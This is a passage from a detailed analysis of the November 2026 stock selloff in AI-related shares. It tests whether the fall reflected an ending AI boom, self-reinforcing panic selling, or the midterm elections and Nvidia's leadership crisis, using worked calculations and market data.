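Lichtenberg collected similar remarks from others on Wall Street. Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank called the market "very oversold", meaning that prices had dropped too far too fast, and said growth and earnings remained strong. David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, said a correction in technology shares was overdue. Chuck Carlson, chief executive of Horizon Investment Services, thought this might be a correction within a bull market. Benedicte Lowe, a strategist at BNP Paribas, saw "panic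 selling" by people unsure whether excitement about AI had already peaked.

These views are less consistent than they seem. Lowe described how people were selling, but did not say they were wrong to sell. Kelly's remark almost contradicts Larkin's, because if a correction was overdue, prices were too high in October and the fall brought them closer to what the companies are worth. Larkin and Chadha's argument, the only one that gives a reason to expect a full recovery, requires that prices were about right in October and too low on 20 November.

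All five work for firms that sell investments, trading services or advice, and those firms lose business when frightened customers sell their investments and leave. The same is true of the blogger Ben Carlson, whose *Risk is a Four Letter Word* (2026) called the fall a "healthy correction" on a site that also advertises a wealth adviser. These commercial ties are a reason to check their evidence but don't show that they are wrong. Other analysts at JPMorgan warned during the same days that the selling might continue.

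### Profits and the economy

Nvidia's results are the best evidence for this view. On 17 November, three days before the fall, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Its data-center business brought in $107.6 billion of that. Net income roughly doubled from a year earlier to $65.3 billion, and gross margin was about 75%.

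Nvidia also forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) called the forecast strong, and *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) noted that it left out China.

However, the January quarter includes an extra week, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026) points out, so it has 14 weeks instead of 13. Per week, the forecast looks much less impressive:

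- third quarter: $115.8 billion ÷ 13 = $8.91 billion a week
- fourth-quarter forecast: $130 billion ÷ 14 = $9.29 billion a week, or 4% more

Three months earlier, the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast was $108 billion, 12% above the previous quarter. The company was now forecasting about a third of that growth. Nvidia tends to forecast cautiously, and it beat the $108 billion by 7%. If it beats the new forecast by the same percentage, weekly revenue will grow by about 12%, still down from 20%. The results were excellent, but an investor who made this calculation had a reason to sell other than panic.

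Nvidia's share price had fallen so far that it no longer assumed much growth. The Kobeissi Letter, an investment newsletter, put the shares at nine times the profit expected over the coming year, according to EconoTimes' *Kobeissi Letter Ties $6 Trillion U.S. Equity Slide to Tech Correction* (2026). The newsletter took this as a sign that no AI bubble was bursting. A simple formula shows why the ratio is low. If a company's profit never changes and all of it reaches shareholders, then:

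value = yearly profit ÷ required return

At a required return of 10%, that makes the company worth ten times its profit. A price of nine times profit therefore implies that Nvidia's profit will eventually shrink. That looks too gloomy for a company that has just doubled its sales, but chipmakers' profits rise and fall a great deal, and their shares often look cheapest just before profits drop, because investors expect the drop. A low ratio is also less reliable when regulators are examining the company's accounts, as they were examining Nvidia's.

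The wider economy gave Larkin fair support at the time. Ro (2026), in *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal*, reported that the profit outlook for S&P 500 companies had only improved, helped by continued job gains and steady consumer spending. He also listed high interest rates, high energy prices and persistent inflation, but these had lasted for months without unsettling the stock market.

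The jobs figures have since weakened. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, though unemployment was only 4.0%, according to HRD America's December article *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. A strong economy with high inflation can also hurt shareholders, because it encourages the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Fed governor Christopher Waller had suggested considering an increase of half a percentage point in December.

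Falling share prices can also damage a sound economy. In the University of Michigan's November survey, people with the largest shareholdings said their finances had worsened. The survey ended on Monday 16 November, so it missed most of the worst week. If these shareholders now spend less, companies will earn less, and some of the pessimism in share prices will prove justified.

### How selling feeds itself

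A fall in prices can force or induce some investors to sell, which lowers prices further. This can happen in at least four ways.

Margin calls are the simplest cause of forced sales. Suppose an investor puts up $100,000, borrows another $100,000 from a broker and buys $200,000 of shares. The broker requires the investor's own stake to be at least 30% of the holding. If the shares fall 20%, the holding is worth $160,000 and the stake is $60,000, or 37.5%, so the investor doesn't have to act. If they fall 30%, the stake is $40,000 out of $140,000, or about 29%, and the investor has to add cash or sell about $6,700 of shares to repay part of the loan. If they fall 40% and the investor hasn't already sold any, the required sale is about $53,000. Forced sales therefore start small and grow quickly as prices fall. Nvidia fell 48% between 6 October and 20 November, enough to reduce the original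 $100,000 stake to $4,000 without earlier sales.

Leveraged funds promise a multiple of an index's daily return, so they have to adjust their holdings every day. A fund with assets A and leverage L, after a daily return of r, has to trade:

A × L × (L − 1) × r

If a fund with $100 million promises three times the Nasdaq's return, it has to sell 100 × 3 × 2 × 0.053 = $31.8 million of exposure on a day when the index falls 5.3%. It usually sells near the end of trading. Hedge funds that borrow have more freedom, but their lenders and risk managers also push them to sell.

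Other funds follow rules based on volatility, the size of recent price swings. A volatility-controlled fund divides its target volatility by the market's to decide what fraction of its assets to hold in shares. If the target is 10% and the market's volatility rises from 15% to 30%, the fund cuts its shares from 67% of its assets to 33%. It sells about half its shares, and the decision doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Trend-following funds sell once prices have been falling for a while.

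Options add a fourth route. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a set price, so worried investors buy puts as insurance. The bank that sells the put loses money if the shares fall, so it protects itself by borrowing some of the shares and selling them, which is called shorting. For a put on 100 shares, it might start by shorting 30. As the price drops and the put becomes more likely to pay out, the bank has to raise that to 60, then 80. This hedging adds to the fall. If banks have mostly bought options from their customers, their hedging steadies the market instead.

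### How much of this happened in November

Trend-following funds sold an estimated $57 billion of shares in a month and ended with a $19 billion bet against US shares, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*. Hedge funds had cut their leverage to the lowest level in five years. The VIX, which measures the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500, reached nearly 36, its highest in 19 months.

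The evidence that volatility-controlled funds sold shares is indirect. The bank Nomura estimated that these funds, which manage about $250 billion, could buy $47.4 billion of US shares within a month if markets calmed, as EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees $47.4 Billion in U.S. Stock Buying If Volatility Eases* (2026) reported. They could buy back that much only if they had already sold a good deal.

There is little evidence on margin calls. The German site FinanzNachrichten.de, in *Erzwungene Liquidationen und Margin Calls* (2026), relayed a Seeking Alpha analysis that reported signs of forced sales by institutions and hedge funds, but these signs don't show how many margin calls there were. Options hedging is no better documented. High demand for puts shows that investors wanted insurance, but not how the banks that sold it were positioned.

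The known sales are also small compared with the losses. The Kobeissi Letter put the fall in US share values at $6 trillion over 45 days. The trend-followers' $57 billion and the $47.4 billion from Nomura's estimate come to about $104 billion. Even if each dollar of selling erased five dollars of value, these sales would explain about $520 billion, or 9% of the loss. Hedge funds could account for much more. Goldman's data cover 1,001 of them, with combined positions of $5.1 trillion, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. Selling 5% of that would add another $255 billion in sales. But much of their selling was probably deliberate, prompted by doubts about AI profits, and would not count as panic in a sound market.

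Small investors changed their minds abruptly. Users of the trading app Robinhood made their second-largest net purchases ever on Thursday 19 November, then on Friday sold more shares in individual companies than on any other day of 2026, according to *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa 2026), an article in a publication that Robinhood owns. John Marshall of Carrick Lane found the same shift in option prices. From mid-August to mid-October small investors had been more bullish than at almost any time in 13 years, but by that Friday their optimism was in about the bottom 11% of its range. Yet Robinhood's users kept buying Nvidia, the best-known AI company, at more than twice the pace of any earlier period, which suggests they were not fleeing AI.

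Kawa himself saw no "outright panic". He pointed to implied correlation, a measure taken from option prices of how closely traders expect shares to move together. For an index of many similar shares, it follows roughly from:

index volatility = volatility of a typical share × √correlation

If option prices imply volatility of 36% for the index and 60% for a typical share, the implied correlation between shares is (36 ÷ 60)² = 0.36. In a general crisis, investors sell everything and the correlation rises toward 1. In the week of 16 November it stayed below 0.5. Traders were not expecting a recession, which supports Larkin's view that the market was sound, but they were still choosing what to sell, which weakens his claim that they panicked.

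The lack of an obvious trigger may be better evidence for self-reinforcing selling. Kawa could name the cause of every other very bad week of the past decade in one word, such as "COVID" or "Tariffs", but not this one. Investors had expected relief after the midterms, Nvidia's results and other events, but none brought a lasting rebound. Kawa argues that investors then stopped waiting for news and sold because prices were falling. The mood outside the market was also bad. Ro lists a run of outages at Microsoft, several large banks, United Airlines and Apple between 12 and 17 November, along with a viral rumor of a 90-day blackout. However, the lack of one clear cause may also mean that there were several.

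### How often corrections become bear markets

Larkin supported his view by counting 15 corrections, 5 of which became bear markets. His count seems to update E*TRADE's *Correction realities* (2025), which found 5 of 14. Both counts cover the S&P 500, which usually swings less than the Nasdaq.

With so few cases, the true rate could be almost anything between unlikely and more likely than not. A standard way to put a 95% range around a share p observed in n cases is the Wilson interval:

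[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 5 in 15, the range is 15% to 58%. Counting differently also changes the answer. Schwab's *Market Correction* finds 6 in 27 since 1974, and Reuters' *S&P 500 correction in six charts* finds 22 in 56 since 1929.

| Corrections counted | Became bear markets | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| From record highs, 1983 to early 2025 | 5 of 14 | 36% | 16–61% |
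| The same, as Larkin updated it | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15–58% |
| Since November 1974 | 6 of 27 | 22% | 11–41% |
| Since 1929 | 22 of 56 | 39% | 28–52% |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if every correction came from the same probability distribution. The 1987 crash and the 2020 pandemic selloff had little in common with each other or with an AI selloff.

According to the study, two corrections, in 1990 and 1998, stopped within a percentage point of the 20% fall that defines a bear market. Two more came close, with the S&P 500 bottoming 19.8% below its record in December 2018 and 18.9% below in April 2025. So investors lost nearly a fifth of their money or more in nine of Larkin's 15 corrections.

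The Nasdaq had already fallen 18.1% by 20 November, so the more relevant comparison is with corrections that went at least that far. Nine of the S&P 500's 15 corrections did, and five of those nine became bear markets. That is 56%, compared with 33% of all 15, though nine cases are an even smaller sample.

Larkin also left out the study's findings on further losses. Only three of the 14 corrections ended on the day they began. In the other 11, the S&P 500 fell a median of another 10.7% and reached its low a median of 38 trading days after the correction began. It fell at least another 10% in six of those 11. The return to a record took from 28 trading days to 1,788, more than seven years. International Business Times' *Nasdaq Entered Correction Territory* (2026) describes a review of ten past Nasdaq corrections, which found that more losses were common in the next month but that the index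 generally recovered over six months.

If the S&P 500's correction follows the median, it will reach its low in mid-January 2027. By 4 December, nine sessions had passed since the correction began, and the fastest of the 11 longer corrections took 11 sessions to reach its low.

### What the rebound is worth as evidence

The Nasdaq-100's rise of more than 6% on Monday 23 November looks like what should follow a panic. But the Nasdaq Composite had many bigger days during the dot-com crash, when it lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. These are some of them, with what the index still had to lose before its final low:

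| Date | Gain that day | Further fall to the low of 9 October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2000 | 7.9% | 68% |
| 5 December 2000 | 10.5% | 61% |
| 3 January 2001 | 14.2% | 57% |
| 18 April 2001 | 8.1% | 46% |
| 8 May 2002 | 7.8% | 34% |

The January 2001 gain followed a surprise interest-rate cut and was the largest in the index's history. Anyone who bought at that day's close and held had lost more than half their money 21 months later. Large gains also come at real turning points. On 9 April 2025 the Nasdaq rose 12.2%, a day after its low, and it later set new records. A large one-day gain is therefore weak evidence of whether a fall is a panic or the early part of a long decline.

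Large gains are common in both because the forces that speed up a fall also work in reverse. Short sellers buy shares back to limit their losses, trend-following funds close their bets against the market, and volatility-controlled funds buy as price swings get smaller. None of these buyers needs to believe AI will be profitable. Monday's rally was also partly a response to the news of Huang's return to Nvidia.

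A better test is how much of the loss the market recovers and whether it keeps those gains. Forced selling pushes prices down only temporarily, so they should recover most of the loss within weeks. By 3 December the Nasdaq had regained 86% of what it lost in the week of 16 November, but the next day's fall reduced that to 62%. At that point it had regained only 31% of its whole loss since the October record. Panic is therefore a reasonable explanation for a good part of that week's fall, but it doesn't explain well the slower decline of the previous six weeks, which has not reversed.

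The recovery may be too recent to count, even for that week. Jonathan Krinsky, chief technical strategist at the broker BTIG, told clients after the fall that the market was "oversold" but not yet "sold out". He expected a bounce but thought a lasting low would take more time, and said prices often fall back to test such a low once or twice first. By 4 December the Nasdaq had not fallen back to its 20 November close.

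## The case that politics and Nvidia's leadership crisis caused the fall

Two days account for more than half of the Nasdaq's 4,982-point fall from its October record. The index lost 1,422 points on 5 November, as investors took in a Democratic victory in the midterm elections. It lost another 1,261 on 20 November, when Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, was investigating Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, and when he returned on 23 November the Nasdaq had its best day since April 2025.

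Investors may have been reacting to particular events rather than giving up on AI profits or panicking without cause. Slower data center approvals in Texas or a dispute in Nvidia's boardroom could hurt AI stocks even if demand for AI kept growing as fast as Amazon expects. This explanation is easier to test than the other two because the events have dates.

### Measuring the effect of news

An event study estimates the effect of a piece of news by comparing what prices did with what they would probably have done without it:

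effect of the news = actual change − expected change

For a single company, the expected change is usually based on how its shares have moved with the market. Suppose a chipmaker's shares tend to move 1.5 times as much as the market, and on the day its chief executive resigns, the market falls 2% and the shares fall 8%. The expected change was −3%, so the estimated effect of the resignation is −5 percentage points. That estimate is informative only if the shares rarely stray that far from the expected change on days without news.

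A whole market has no such outside benchmark. Its expected change on a given day is close to zero (a market that rises 10% a year rises about 0.04% a day), so nearly all of a large daily move counts as unexpected.

The estimate is reliable only if nothing else affected the price at the same time. If two pieces of news arrive on the same day, the price change shows only their combined effect. A fall of 5% could be −5% and 0%, −1% and −4%, or +2% and −7%. Looking at the minutes around an announcement helps separate the effects, but only if investors worked out what it meant within those minutes.

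Prices also respond only to the part of the news that investors did not expect. If investors think a party has a 70% chance of winning, and its victory would make shares worth 10% less than its defeat, prices already include a 7% loss before the vote. A win then lowers prices by roughly another 3%, so a study of election day alone would miss most of the effect.

### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several governorships, including some in states with many data centers (Almazora, *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections*, 2026). Investors feared that the winners would slow data center construction. Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, had called for a national moratorium on data centers. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa's campaign wanted to pause approvals until lawmakers adopted protections, and in Ohio,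 Governor-elect Amy Acton's campaign backed a conditional moratorium (EconoTimes, *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains*, 2026).

None of these proposals was law on 5 November, and the winners do not take office until January. A national moratorium would need President Trump's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override his veto. The states are the more realistic threat because they can delay construction without federal action. Melissa Brown of the investment software company SimCorp thought politicians were unlikely to stop construction, but said any slowdown would worry investors because AI's growth had depended on building quickly.

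The awkward fact for this explanation is that shares rose on Wednesday 4 November, when investors already knew the main results. The Associated Press attributed that rally to hopes that a divided government would make sweeping policy changes less likely. The same election was apparently good news on Wednesday and terrible news on Thursday, and the estimate of its effect on the S&P 500 depends on which days one counts:

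- Wednesday only: +1.6%
- Thursday only: −4.4%
- both days: −2.8%

Investors may have looked first at Congress and only later at the governors and their plans for data centers. That is plausible, but one can find a similar explanation afterwards for almost any pattern of prices.

Thursday's fall was too big to be ordinary noise. The VIX rose 61.89% that day to 26.89, so it had stood at about 16.6 the evening before. Dividing 16.6 by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 1.05%. The S&P 500 fell more than four times as much. But the size of the fall doesn't show what caused it, and there were other possible causes. Two Federal Reserve officials hinted at further interest-rate rises that day, Qualcomm reported disappointing smartphone-chip sales, and investors had doubted the prices of AI stocks since before the election. EconoTimes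 concluded that market coverage had not established the election as the sole cause.

*Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund* (Mauck, 2026) points out that Nvidia had no company news that morning. The stock was still down about 9% during the day, which favors an industry-wide cause, such as fear of a construction slowdown. Jay Hatfield of Infrastructure Capital Advisors called the fall "a true panic" that was entirely about chip stocks and a possible slowdown in AI.

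The reaction still looks large for the policies in question. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 11.48% on Thursday. Suppose every chip sale in the world slipped by exactly one year and nothing else changed. At a required return of 10%, the chipmakers would lose:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.10 = 9.1% of their value

Construction pauses in a few states would delay only some sales, and companies could build elsewhere. To justify a fall of more than 11%, investors had to expect politicians to make companies cancel a good part of their construction, or expect a delay to expose another weakness, such as chips that lose value quickly or builders that cannot keep borrowing. In the second case, the election would have triggered the fall, but much of the damage would come from weaknesses that already worry people who think the boom is ending.

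By 13 November the Nasdaq had regained 58% of what it lost on the 5th, though the election results had not changed and coverage of the rebound mentioned no governor-elect dropping a plan. The chip index had already lost about 10% over the two sessions before election day. Investors who expected a Democratic victory might have sold early, in which case any estimate of the election's effect from 4 and 5 November would be too low. There is no good way to tell without knowing what odds they gave the Democrats.

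Politics explains the 20 November fall less well. NPR listed the election results among investors' worries that day, but the results were more than two weeks old. Barclays analysts later wrote that the risks facing AI should make building "slower and more selective rather than derail it", according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia’s CEO* (2026). That seems a sensible reading of the winning candidates' proposals.

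### Taxes, tariffs and interest rates

Trump has threatened to tax companies that build data centers abroad. The election makes the threat matter more, because if states restrict building at home, companies would look overseas, and a tax would make that more expensive. But a new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and NPR's account of 20 November does not list the threat among the causes of the fall.

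His tariff plans could raise the cost of building in the United States, which imports much of its computing equipment. If a tariff made servers 10% more expensive, the four big builders would need revenue of about $250 billion a year to repay their 2026 spending, up from about $232 billion, on the assumptions used earlier. The added cost would be real, but much smaller than if servers wore out in three years instead of six.

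Judging by the market reports, tariffs came too late to have caused the loss on 20 November. *Nasdaq Plunges 4% Intraday Before Dip Buyers Rescue Markets From Steeper Losses* (Prior, 2026) linked "fresh US tariff proposals" to the drop on Wednesday 25 November, when the Nasdaq fell more than 4% before recovering most of the loss. By then the index had already lost its gain for the year and regained it.

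Interest rates had been a worry for longer. The Federal Reserve raised rates in September and held them in October, when two officials, Beth Hammack and Lisa Cook, dissented. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for data centers, and they also make distant profits worth less today. For a company whose payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate:

value = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

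If the required return rises from 9% to 9.25%, a company growing at 2% a year loses 3.4% of its value, and one growing at 6% loses 7.7%. AI stocks are therefore more exposed than most, because so much of their expected profit comes later.

But investors mostly expected the December rate increase already. On 13 November the government reported that producer prices had risen 6.5% in a year, the most since November 2022. Futures traders raised the odds of a quarter-point increase in December from 85% to 90%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday But Ends the Week Up* (2026). That raised the expected rate for December by about 0.0125 percentage points (0.05 × 0.25). Stocks opened higher after the report because prices had risen slightly less over the month than economists forecast, but fell later in the day.

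Bond prices also suggest that fear of higher rates didn't drive investors out of shares on 5 or 20 November. If it had, they should have sold long-term government bonds too, but they bought them, and the ten-year yield fell on both days. Buying for safety can hide some worry about rates, so this doesn't show that rates had no effect. They probably lowered what investors would pay for AI stocks throughout the autumn but didn't cause the collapse in prices on those two days.

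### Huang's resignation and return

On 12 November NVIDIA announced that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. He left after reports about his personal relationships, one of which raised national-security questions. The board had accepted his resignation the day before, and the company gave no reason for it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026).

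Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. Harvey Jones, a technology executive and investor, became the board's first chair. He said he expected operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption. The company began looking for a permanent chief executive.

Jones went further on the 17 November earnings call, saying the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Huang said the same day that he would be honored to return if the board judged it best (Almazora, 2026, *Back by popular demand*). Over the following days, an open letter asking for his return gathered more than 206,000 signatures, two investment firms that owned Nvidia shares asked the board to keep his return possible, and Trump publicly backed him.

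The board gave way on Monday 23 November, when NVIDIA announced Huang's return to all three roles. Directors had voted unanimously after a series of meetings with him. According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), they said they were satisfied with his candor and, after hearing from senior US officials, confident that his return posed no national-security risk. Kress remained finance chief and Jones remained chair. Trump told CNBC that his own intervention had been "very important", so by then the political and Nvidia stories had partly merged.

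Nvidia's shares rose 31.48% that day and added nearly $1 trillion of market value, the largest one-day increase any company has recorded, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The Nasdaq rose 6.51% to 24,089.56. Thomas Martin of the investment firm Globalt told Reuters that the day confirmed the idea that Huang was "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade".

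The days around Huang's resignation suggest a more modest effect. On Monday 9 November, with Huang already under pressure, Nvidia fell between 4% and 6% while the Nasdaq rose, according to *NASDAQ steigt am Montag trotz Ausverkauf bei Nvidia* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten.de. On the day Nvidia announced his resignation, its shares fell 12% to 14% at the open but were down only about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). They lost another 2% on Friday, but the Nasdaq still finished the week higher.

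Cullen Rogers of Wedbush Fund Advisers said at the time that whether Nvidia could perform without its founder was "a Nvidia question, not an AI question". That week's share price moves seem to support his view. But AMD fell 8.8% on the Friday, more than four times as much as Nvidia. José Torres of Interactive Brokers blamed mounting evidence that Nvidia's chips were reaching the wrong hands in China, which could lead to tighter rules for every chipmaker. Nvidia's troubles could therefore hurt its rivals through export policy, regardless of who was running the company.

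### How much of the index's fall came from Nvidia

A company's direct contribution to the change in the Nasdaq is its weight multiplied by its own change. *Fidelity's Broader Nasdaq ETF Has a Surprise for QQQ Investors* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes a Fidelity fund that tracks the whole index, and the fund's holdings are a good substitute for the official weights. Nvidia made up 11.39% of the fund on 31 May, according to ETF Database, and 11.46% in mid-July, according to Pensions & Investments.

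Those weights are too high for late November, because Nvidia had fallen much further than the rest of the index. The correction is:

new weight = old weight × (1 + Nvidia's change) ÷ (1 + index's change)

If Nvidia still made up 11.46% of the index at the October record, its 48% fall by 20 November, against 18.1% for the index, took its weight down to 11.46% × 0.52 ÷ 0.819 = 7.3%. The same method gives 8.0% for the evening before. Nvidia's direct contributions were then roughly these:

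| Period | Nasdaq | Nvidia | Nvidia's weight at the start | Direct contribution | Share of the index's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct to 13 Nov | −8.9% | −32% | 11.5% | −3.7 points | 42% |
| 16 to 19 Nov | −5.0% | −10% | 8.5% | −0.9 points | 18% |
| 20 Nov | −5.3% | −13.8% | 8.0% | −1.1 points | 21% |
| 23 Nov | +6.5% | +31.5% | 7.3% | +2.3 points | 35% |

Points here are percentage points of the index. NPR reported Nvidia's 13.8% fall on 20 November. Cailian Press gave 14.01%, which would leave the other columns unchanged. The October weight is a guess, but the results don't depend on it much. If it was 13%, Nvidia's share of the index's move rises to 24% on 20 November and 40% on 23 November. The Nasdaq-100 gained more than $2 trillion on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), and Nvidia gained just under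 $1 trillion, so Nvidia supplied less than half of the rise even in the smaller index. Using July's weight without the correction would give 55% for the Composite, which is clearly too high.

On 20 November, about four fifths of the Nasdaq's fall came from companies other than Nvidia. Their shares fell by an average of about 4.5%, which would have erased the index's 2.7% gain for the year even if Nvidia's price had not moved.

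Nvidia contributed most to the Nasdaq's fall during the slow decline before the final week, and much of its contribution came before Huang's position was in doubt. By 20 November its shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row.

### What Huang can account for

Not all of Nvidia's fall on 20 November was about Nvidia. The chip index fell 10.7% that day, and using it as the expected change gives a simple event study:

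- 20 November: −13.8% − (−10.7%) = −3.1%
- 23 November: 31.5% − 14% = +17.5%

Multiplied by Nvidia's weight in the Nasdaq, the −3.1% comes to about 0.25 percentage points of the index's 5.3% fall, or one twentieth. The +17.5% comes to about 1.3 points of Monday's rise, or one fifth. Both figures are slightly too small because the chip index includes Nvidia.

They could be much too small if Nvidia's crisis also caused other chipmakers to fall. That probably happened to some extent. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, rose 22.3% on 23 November, and shares of similar companies had sold off after Huang left. Nvidia has also used its own balance sheet to support sales, so doubts about its finances could spread to its customers. But it is hard to see why Huang's resignation, announced on 12 November in a week when the Nasdaq rose, would bring down the rest of the index by 4.5% on the 20th.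 The board's refusal to take him back also came three days before that fall.

The new information about Nvidia on 20 November was the SEC investigation. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*, and Almazora both tied the day's drop to it, while NPR emphasized anxiety about AI building and Huang's departure. Nobody can separate the effects of these factors using one day's prices. Japanese and South Korean shares had also dropped more than 5% before US trading began, so investors had other reasons to sell.

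Monday's rally is better evidence that Huang mattered, because his return was a surprise, but other news may also have lifted the market. The Associated Press reported that futures were already pointing to a rise before the announcement. Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed to supply OpenAI with computing power, and its shares rose 12.3%. Oil prices fell sharply. The market was also very volatile by then. The VIX was at about 36 on Friday evening, which implies a typical daily move of around 2.3% in the S&P 500. Monday's 4.7% rise was about twice that, while the move on 5 November was four times the typical size at that time.

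The rally didn't last with Huang in charge, either. Choe (2026) reported in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that AI stocks fell again on Tuesday 24 November while much of the rest of the market rose. The Nasdaq lost 1.5% that day and 0.6% on Wednesday, giving back about a third of Monday's gain.

Some of Nvidia's troubles remained. Ben Preston, a fund manager at Orbis, had warned that Huang's return might not resolve them. The board was still investigating whether a foreign spy had targeted Huang, and lawmakers from both parties criticized his reinstatement. House committees were looking into whether advanced Nvidia chips had reached China. Nvidia's shares slid again on 2 December after Huang testified behind closed doors (Mauck, 2026, *Nvidia Slides After Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill Testimony*).

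Nvidia made the largest one-day gain in value on record on Monday, but at the close it was still worth about 32% less than at its October peak. Huang's absence cannot explain the remaining loss, because he had already returned.

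## Which shares and markets fell, and which explanation fits

Another way to compare the three explanations is to look at which other prices fell with the Nasdaq. If the AI boom is ending, a cereal maker's shares should hold up fairly well. If investors panicked, those shares should fall with everything else and soon recover.

No single explanation fits the whole autumn. In October, AI stocks fell while most other shares rose, which suggests that investors lowered their estimate of what AI will earn. From 16 to 19 November, nearly everything fell. On 20 November, AI stocks again fell much further than the rest.

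| Explanation | Should fall most | Should hold up | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI boom is ending | Chipmakers and indebted data-center companies | Companies with little connection to AI | AI stocks stay low, and AI companies' bond yields stay high |
| Investors panicked | Nearly all shares | Government bonds | Most losses reverse within weeks |
| Politics or Nvidia's crisis | US data-center builders and their suppliers, or Nvidia | Comparable companies abroad, or Nvidia's rivals | Prices recover if the news reverses |

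An observation helps to choose between two explanations, A and B, only if it is more likely under one of them:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if A) ÷ P(observation if B)

Suppose an ending boom and a political scare seem equally likely, and chip stocks then fall 11%. If a fall that large had a 60% chance in an ending boom and a 50% chance in a political scare (both numbers are made up), it would move the odds only from 1:1 to 1.2:1 in favor of the ending boom. Many of the most dramatic figures from November likewise do little to distinguish the two explanations.

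### Two different falls in one week

The week of 16 November looks like one long AI selloff until one separates Friday from the four days before it.

| | 16–19 Nov | 20 Nov | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −6.2% | −1.9% | −8.0% |
| S&P 500 | −5.1% | −3.7% | −8.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.0% | −5.3% | −10.0% |
| Russell 2000 | −4.9% | −2.8% | −7.5% |
| Technology shares in the S&P 500 | about −5.5% | −7.1% | −12.2% |
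| All other shares in the S&P 500 | about −4.9% | about −1.7% | −6.6% |

The weekly figures in the last two rows come from *Beneath the Index* (Der Stieg, 2026), a newsletter about the S&P 500. Technology's loss on the 20th comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The approximate figures are derived from these and could be off by a few tenths because the two sources may sort companies into sectors differently.

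From Monday to Thursday, the Nasdaq did no worse than the S&P 500, and the Dow, which has less technology in it, fell the most. Part of the Dow's loss was still related to AI, because Caterpillar, a Dow member that sells equipment for building data centers, lost 15% that week. But the Nasdaq lost about as many points in those four days as on Friday, so about half of its loss for the week came while other shares were falling just as fast.

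Losses were most uniform on Thursday 19 November, when more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, according to ABC News, and all four indexes lost between 2.0% and 2.3%. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's debut caused Thursday's fall, because investors who were selling technology shares to buy Anthropic had no reason to sell small companies as heavily.

Some of that week's worries had little to do with AI. On Tuesday banks and utilities fell more than any other sectors, Home Depot gave a disappointing outlook, and an index of home builders' confidence reached its lowest level since April 2012 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026). On Wednesday the Nasdaq rose 0.4% while the Dow fell 1.1%. Energy shares fell 3.5% as oil prices dropped, and minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting strengthened expectations of a rate rise (Xinhua,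 *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles*, 2026).

Interest rates are a poor explanation for the falls of 5 and 20 November, but a more plausible one for part of the loss from 16 to 19 November, which ended with the ten-year yield above 5%. Even then, worries about rates overlapped with worries about AI. The Fed's minutes also covered AI companies' fast-growing debts, off-balance-sheet leases and circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers.

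### Friday's losses by type of company

Shares in four of the largest chipmakers fell by similar percentages on 20 November: Micron by 13.9%, Nvidia by 13.8%, AMD by 13.3% and Broadcom by 12.1% (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*). The memory-chip maker Sandisk lost more than 16% (Prior, 2026, *Wall Street Enters Correction Territory*). Suppliers of other data-center equipment fell about as far. The optical-cable maker Corning lost 10.9%, and the power-equipment company Bloom Energy lost 15.3%.

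Nvidia's own troubles don't easily explain AMD's fall. AMD sells rival chips, so an investigation of Nvidia's accounts should help it win customers, or at least hurt it less than Nvidia. The investigation could still have hurt AMD if investors thought it would reveal weaker demand for AI chips in general, but then their underlying worry would be about the AI boom.

Indebted data-center companies should have done even worse than chipmakers if investors were mainly afraid that lending would dry up, because debt magnifies shareholders' losses:

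loss on the shares = loss on the whole business ÷ fraction that shareholders own

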